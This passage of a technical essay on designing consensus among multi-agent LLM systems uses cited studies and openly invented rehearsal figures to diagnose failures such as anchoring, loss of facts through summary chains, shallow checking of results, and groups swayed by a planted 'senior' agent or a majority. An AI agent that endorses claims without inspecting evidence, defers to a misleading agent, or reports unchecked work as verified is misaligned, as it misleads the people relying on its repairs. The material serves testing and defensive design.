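Other figures from the study don't depend on these labels. When most agents started with a wrong answer, the group stayed wrong about two-thirds of the time. A correct minority lost in 11 percent of debates with three agents and 18 percent with seven. Agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether the group was right. It rose more during debates that ended wrong, and finished at 89 percent in those debates, compared with 93 percent in debates that ended right. Giving agents access to source material cut failures on two sets of multi-step questions from 75 to 36 percent. Increasing the team from three to seven agents made no significant difference.

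### From symptom to setting

To diagnose a group, the designer needs a record of each agent's answer in every round, the time it answered, and the messages it had read and files it had opened by then. It also helps to let the remaining agents finish after the group reaches its quorum, without acting on their answers. The last column of the table gives the closest label in the study by Pitre and colleagues, though the match is loose.

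| Symptom in the logs | Likely mechanism | Setting to change | Closest label, with number of debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that arrive after the decision often contradict it | The quorum is too low, so a few chance errors can reach it | Raise the quorum, or require a second vote | Premature closure on incomplete evidence, 367 |
| One answer leads for several rounds without passing, and usually proves right | The quorum is too high, so a few slow or mistaken agents block the decision | Lower the quorum for repairs the shop can undo | None, because a moderator chose when agents disagreed |
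| Support grows, but few of the new supporters open any files | Agents endorse without inspecting | Count only agents whose action logs show that they opened the evidence | Social convergence without verification, 1,053 |
| The final answer changes when the same findings appear in a different order | An early answer acts as an anchor | Seal the first answers, hide the totals and shuffle the options | Anchor-driven lock-in, 571 |
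| Two camps stay level and repeat the same arguments | There is a tie and no inhibition to break it | Have challenged agents recheck from "undecided", or repeat the vote with new evidence | Failed recovery after disagreement, 631 |
| Old votes still count after a failed repair or a new finding | The commitment never expires | Add expiry times and triggers for reopening | Persistent wrong framing after correction, 1,993 |

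Quick agreement is often a good sign, so it isn't on the list. In the same study, groups that agreed after one round were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for longer debates, probably because agents settle easy questions quickly. Quick agreement is a concern only if few agents opened the evidence.

Unstable answers can look like a tie but need a different fix. If the leading option keeps changing, the program may be replacing old votes with new ones when it should add them.

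Some ties need a mediator. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents with conflicting customs planned a festival. When a fourth agent only summarised their positions, one of three runs reached the researchers' threshold for agreement, and only intermittently. When it also proposed compromises, all three runs passed the threshold and stayed above it. Compromise was possible because a festival can include both a silent hour and a performance. The shop's agents can't compromise between two diagnoses, so their mediator should propose a test that would distinguish between them.

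When a run fails and the designer can't see which agent went wrong, the agents can help find out. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had each agent review its own part of the session and list its suspects, then vote privately on the source of the failure. Sharing the reviews made the diagnosis worse. Letting the agents question each other afterwards didn't repair the damage, and it greatly increased the cost. The designer should therefore interview the agents separately.

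### When later agents see only a summary

A chain of software agents can fail because the agent that makes the decision may have seen only another agent's summary of a third agent's report. The insect colonies don't fail this way, because recruited bees and ants inspect a nest themselves before they recruit others, and the ants that nestmates carry there take no part in choosing it.

Huang and colleagues tested this with a chain of three agents that turned a product report into an advertisement. The first agent read the report, the second saw only the first's interpretation, and the third saw only the second's draft. Another model, GPT-5, scored the final text for distortion from 1 to 10. A score of 4 to 6 meant that the text left out important limits, such as a device being waterproof only in a pool. Average scores for five products ranged from 5.7 to 7.3. Of 61 distortions, 32 were omissions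 and 24 were exaggerations. A chain that diagnoses faults might exaggerate less, because advertising encourages exaggeration, but it could still omit things, as any summary can.

Suppose each summary keeps a decisive fact with probability s. After h hand-offs, the fact survives with probability sʰ, so with s = 0.8 it reaches the end of three hand-offs only 51 percent of the time. Later agents can't make up for this by thinking harder. The argument that Tran and Kiela made for single agents applies at every step of a chain. If C is the original record and M₁, M₂ and M₃ are successive summaries, each written from the previous one alone, then

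I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M₁) ≥ I(Y; M₂) ≥ I(Y; M₃)

where I measures how much each text reveals about the right answer Y. Adding voters at the end doesn't help either, because ten agents that read M₃ all lack the same facts.

Agents in a chain may also fail to ask for missing information. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as one for a trip to a city whose name several places share. The model asked what the user meant when it worked alone. As the first agent in a chain, it didn't ask in any of four scenarios, each run three times, and neither did the agents that carried out the work. GPT-4o is an old model, and the prompts didn't encourage questions, so a current system may do better. The shop can make questions easier by letting every agent send work back with a question instead of passing it on or finishing it.

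Studies of complete systems have found similar faults. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the Berkeley failure taxonomy by closely analysing 150 recorded runs. They then used its 14 kinds of failure to label more than 1,600 runs of seven agent systems. The failures fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of the result. Agents sometimes withheld information that others needed, or ignored what others told them. Checks were often shallow. For example, one system checked that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall goal raised one system's success on programming tasks by 15.6 percentage points.

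*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* (2026) describes a case of weak checking in a chain of summaries. The later stages of a forecasting chain produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence. It is a single case, but it shows why the shop shouldn't treat a confident report as a checked one.

A designer can measure the loss by planting a distinctive fact in the original logs and noting where it disappears. Showing every agent everything would prevent the loss, but Huang and colleagues point out that this uses many more tokens. A remedy that uses fewer is to link each claim to its source record and have the last agent before the repair open the links its decision depends on. After the repair, an agent should make a test purchase to check that the shop's actual goal is met.

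### Preparing the rehearsals

The shop's engineers can build rehearsals by causing known faults in a copy of the shop. Many of these should include a harmless software release shortly before the failure, because agents tested without misleading clues will seem more reliable than they are. Suppose the engineers prepare 300 outages and set aside 100 for a final check. The shop's results below are invented to show how the tests work.

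The shop can run these tests because it controls all ten agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this singular governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government. They note that failures between different organisations' agents can be beyond any one organisation's controls. If the payment firm's own agent supplied some of the evidence, the shop could test how its agents respond to false reports from that agent, but couldn't rerun the firm's side of the exchange.

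### A solo agent and a plain vote at equal cost

The group should be compared with a plain vote and a solo agent that have the same computing budget. In its first version, the shop's group collects each agent's answer privately, shares the log entries the answers were based on, and votes again. If fewer than eight agents agree, it holds up to two more rounds, then calls the engineer if there is still no agreement. This takes about 24 one-minute checks per outage, so the plain vote gets 24 agents that each answer once. The solo agent may use the same number of tokens as the group but can stop when it is ready.

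| Procedure | Wrong repairs in 200 outages | Average minutes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo agent | 26 | 6.0 | $860 |
| Plain vote | 40 | 1.0 | $500 |
| Group, first version | 18 | 3.2 | $500 |

The cost is $100 for each minute plus $2,000 for each wrong repair, averaged over all outages. The minutes include a ten-minute wait whenever the group calls the engineer. Discussion prevents more than half of the vote's mistakes, but the delay cancels the whole saving. If the shop can't improve the group, it should use the plain vote, which is easier to maintain.

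### Replaying the same start

The next test measures how much the result depends on chance during the discussion. The engineers choose 20 outages with divided first votes and save the agents' sealed answers. They then run the discussion ten times from those answers, much as the Music Lab ran parallel worlds with the same songs. Counting the saved answers would give the same result every time, so any difference between the runs comes from the discussion.

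If R is the number of runs and cᵢ is the number that end with cause i in the lead, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is

1 − Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (R(R − 1))

If six runs on an outage end with the database as the cause and four with the release, the share of pairs that disagree is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53 percent. When two runs give different causes, at least one is wrong, so the average error rate must be at least half the share of disagreeing pairs. This makes the test useful even for old outages whose true cause nobody established. Low disagreement doesn't show that the answers are right, because a group can give the same wrong answer every time.

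Across the 20 outages, an average of 30 percent of pairs disagree, so the leading diagnosis must be wrong at least 15 percent of the time. In the logs, agents often switch to whichever cause has the higher running total. When the engineers hide the totals and shuffle the order of the causes, the figure falls to 12 percent.

### A planted wrong leader

An agent with an impressive title can mislead a group even when another agent has already given the right answer. Huang and colleagues built a chain of five agents to choose a medical treatment. The second agent recommended the right plan from clinical guidelines, and the third, scripted as a biased senior clinician, recommended a wrong one. One of the last two agents had the job of auditing the plan. When the prompts for those two agents mentioned the clinician's experience, the chain chose the wrong plan in all ten runs, even though the prompts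 also included a warning that authorities can be mistaken. It chose the wrong plan in none of ten runs when the prompts didn't mention the clinician's experience.

Ten runs are enough to show a difference that large, but not to show that a system is safe. If the true failure rate were 26 percent, all ten runs would still succeed about 5 percent of the time.

A majority can sway an orchestrator too. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, seven agents that had read customer reviews blamed a phone's problems on its processor speed, while three engineer agents had found the real cause, a software fault. The moderator at first favoured the engineers' repair, but finally chose the majority's in all four runs.

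The shop's engineers take 40 outages that the group normally gets right and add a scripted agent that argues for the wrong cause. They run each outage twice, once with the agent unlabelled and once with it introduced as a senior engineer, to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the title. The group chooses the wrong repair 5 times when the agent is unlabelled and 14 times when it has the title. The action logs show that most of the agents that followed the "senior engineer" hadn't opened any records.

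The engineers now count an endorsement only if the agent has opened the record it relies on. With the labelled leader, wrong repairs fall from 14 to 3 at a quorum of seven, and to 8 at a quorum of six. They also test the group with a leader that is right, since a group that ignored every leader would pass the first test. On 20 outages where the first vote is wrong, the group accepts the right leader's correction 15 times under the old rule and 16 times under the new one. The new rule therefore seems to protect the group from a wrong leader without reducing how often it accepts a valid correction.

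### Late counter-evidence

A group can also keep following a plan after the facts have changed. Huang and colleagues tested a chain of three share-trading agents whose user had either told them never to sell or wrongly expected a company takeover. Later news contradicted the user, and the agents' main goal was to protect the user's money, but they changed course early in only one of 12 runs. In some of the other runs, they sold after a market crash or a halt in trading, when the user had already lost money. The agents may have been obeying the user more than defending a belief, so the result is only indirect evidence about lock-in. The shop should still expect agents to keep following an instruction such as "the release caused this" after the evidence no longer supports it.

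To test this, the engineers hide the decisive record until the group has committed to a wrong cause, then add it to the shared log a minute later. In the first version, the group corrects itself in 11 of 40 outages. In most of the others, no agent opens the new record. The engineers then add a trigger that sends any new record to every agent that endorsed the diagnosis. With the trigger, the group corrects itself in 33 of 40 outages, after an average of 1.5 minutes.

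The control for this test needs more cases than the test itself. The group's commitments are right about 20 times as often as they are wrong, so a trigger that overturns even a few right ones can do more harm than good. With the trigger, the group corrects 22 more of the 40 wrong commitments, or 55 percent. If misleading records were as common as decisive ones and the trigger made the group abandon one right commitment in 40, the harm would nearly cancel the benefit. The engineers add a suspicious but irrelevant record to 160 outages that the group has diagnosed correctly. The group abandons the right cause in two of them, which is rare enough to justify keeping the trigger.

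### Error against time for each quorum

With the totals hidden, endorsements tied to evidence and the trigger in place, the engineers run the 200 outages again to choose the quorum. They let every discussion continue to its last permitted round, then work out from the records when each quorum would have stopped it, so they don't need separate runs for each quorum. The comparison is also fairer because every quorum is tested on the same discussions.

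| Quorum | Wrong repairs | Calls to the engineer | Average minutes, including the engineer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 2.2 | $360 |
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 2.6 | $350 |
| 8 | 7 | 16 | 3.4 | $410 |
| 9 | 6 | 44 | 5.3 | $590 |
| 10 | 5 | 96 | 8.4 | $890 |

The five points form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens when the percentage of wrong repairs is plotted against minutes. At the shop's prices, an extra minute is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than five percentage points. Raising the quorum from six to seven lowers the error rate by 2.5 points for an extra 0.4 minutes, or about six points a minute. Raising it from seven to eight lowers the rate by only one point for an extra 0.8 minutes.

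The curve never reaches zero because all ten agents agree on the wrong cause in five outages. The engineers should examine each of the five and, if most of the errors come from one misleading log, give the agents another source of evidence.

The $10 difference between quorums of six and seven depends on a few outages, so chance could easily reverse it. The planted-leader test is a better reason to choose seven, since the wrong leader won 3 times in 40 with a quorum of seven and 8 times in 40 with a quorum of six. The shop's original rule of eight agents in ten costs about $60 more per outage than a quorum of seven.

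The engineers then try the chosen quorum on the 100 outages they set aside. The agents make six wrong repairs and take 2.7 minutes on average, for a cost of $390. That is slightly worse than the first result but still clearly cheaper than the plain vote. Results often get slightly worse like this when a designer picks the setting that did best on one set of cases and then tries it on another.

These results support a quorum of seven only for repairs the shop can undo. For a repair that could cost $50,000, calling the engineer every time costs $1,000, so acting alone would be cheaper only if the group were wrong less than about 1.5 percent of the time. To show that with 95 percent confidence, the group would need about 200 rehearsals with no wrong repairs, but it made nine wrong repairs. The engineer should approve every irreversible repair.

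The shop should repeat the replay and planted-leader tests before moving its agents to a new model, because the new model may follow majorities more strongly.
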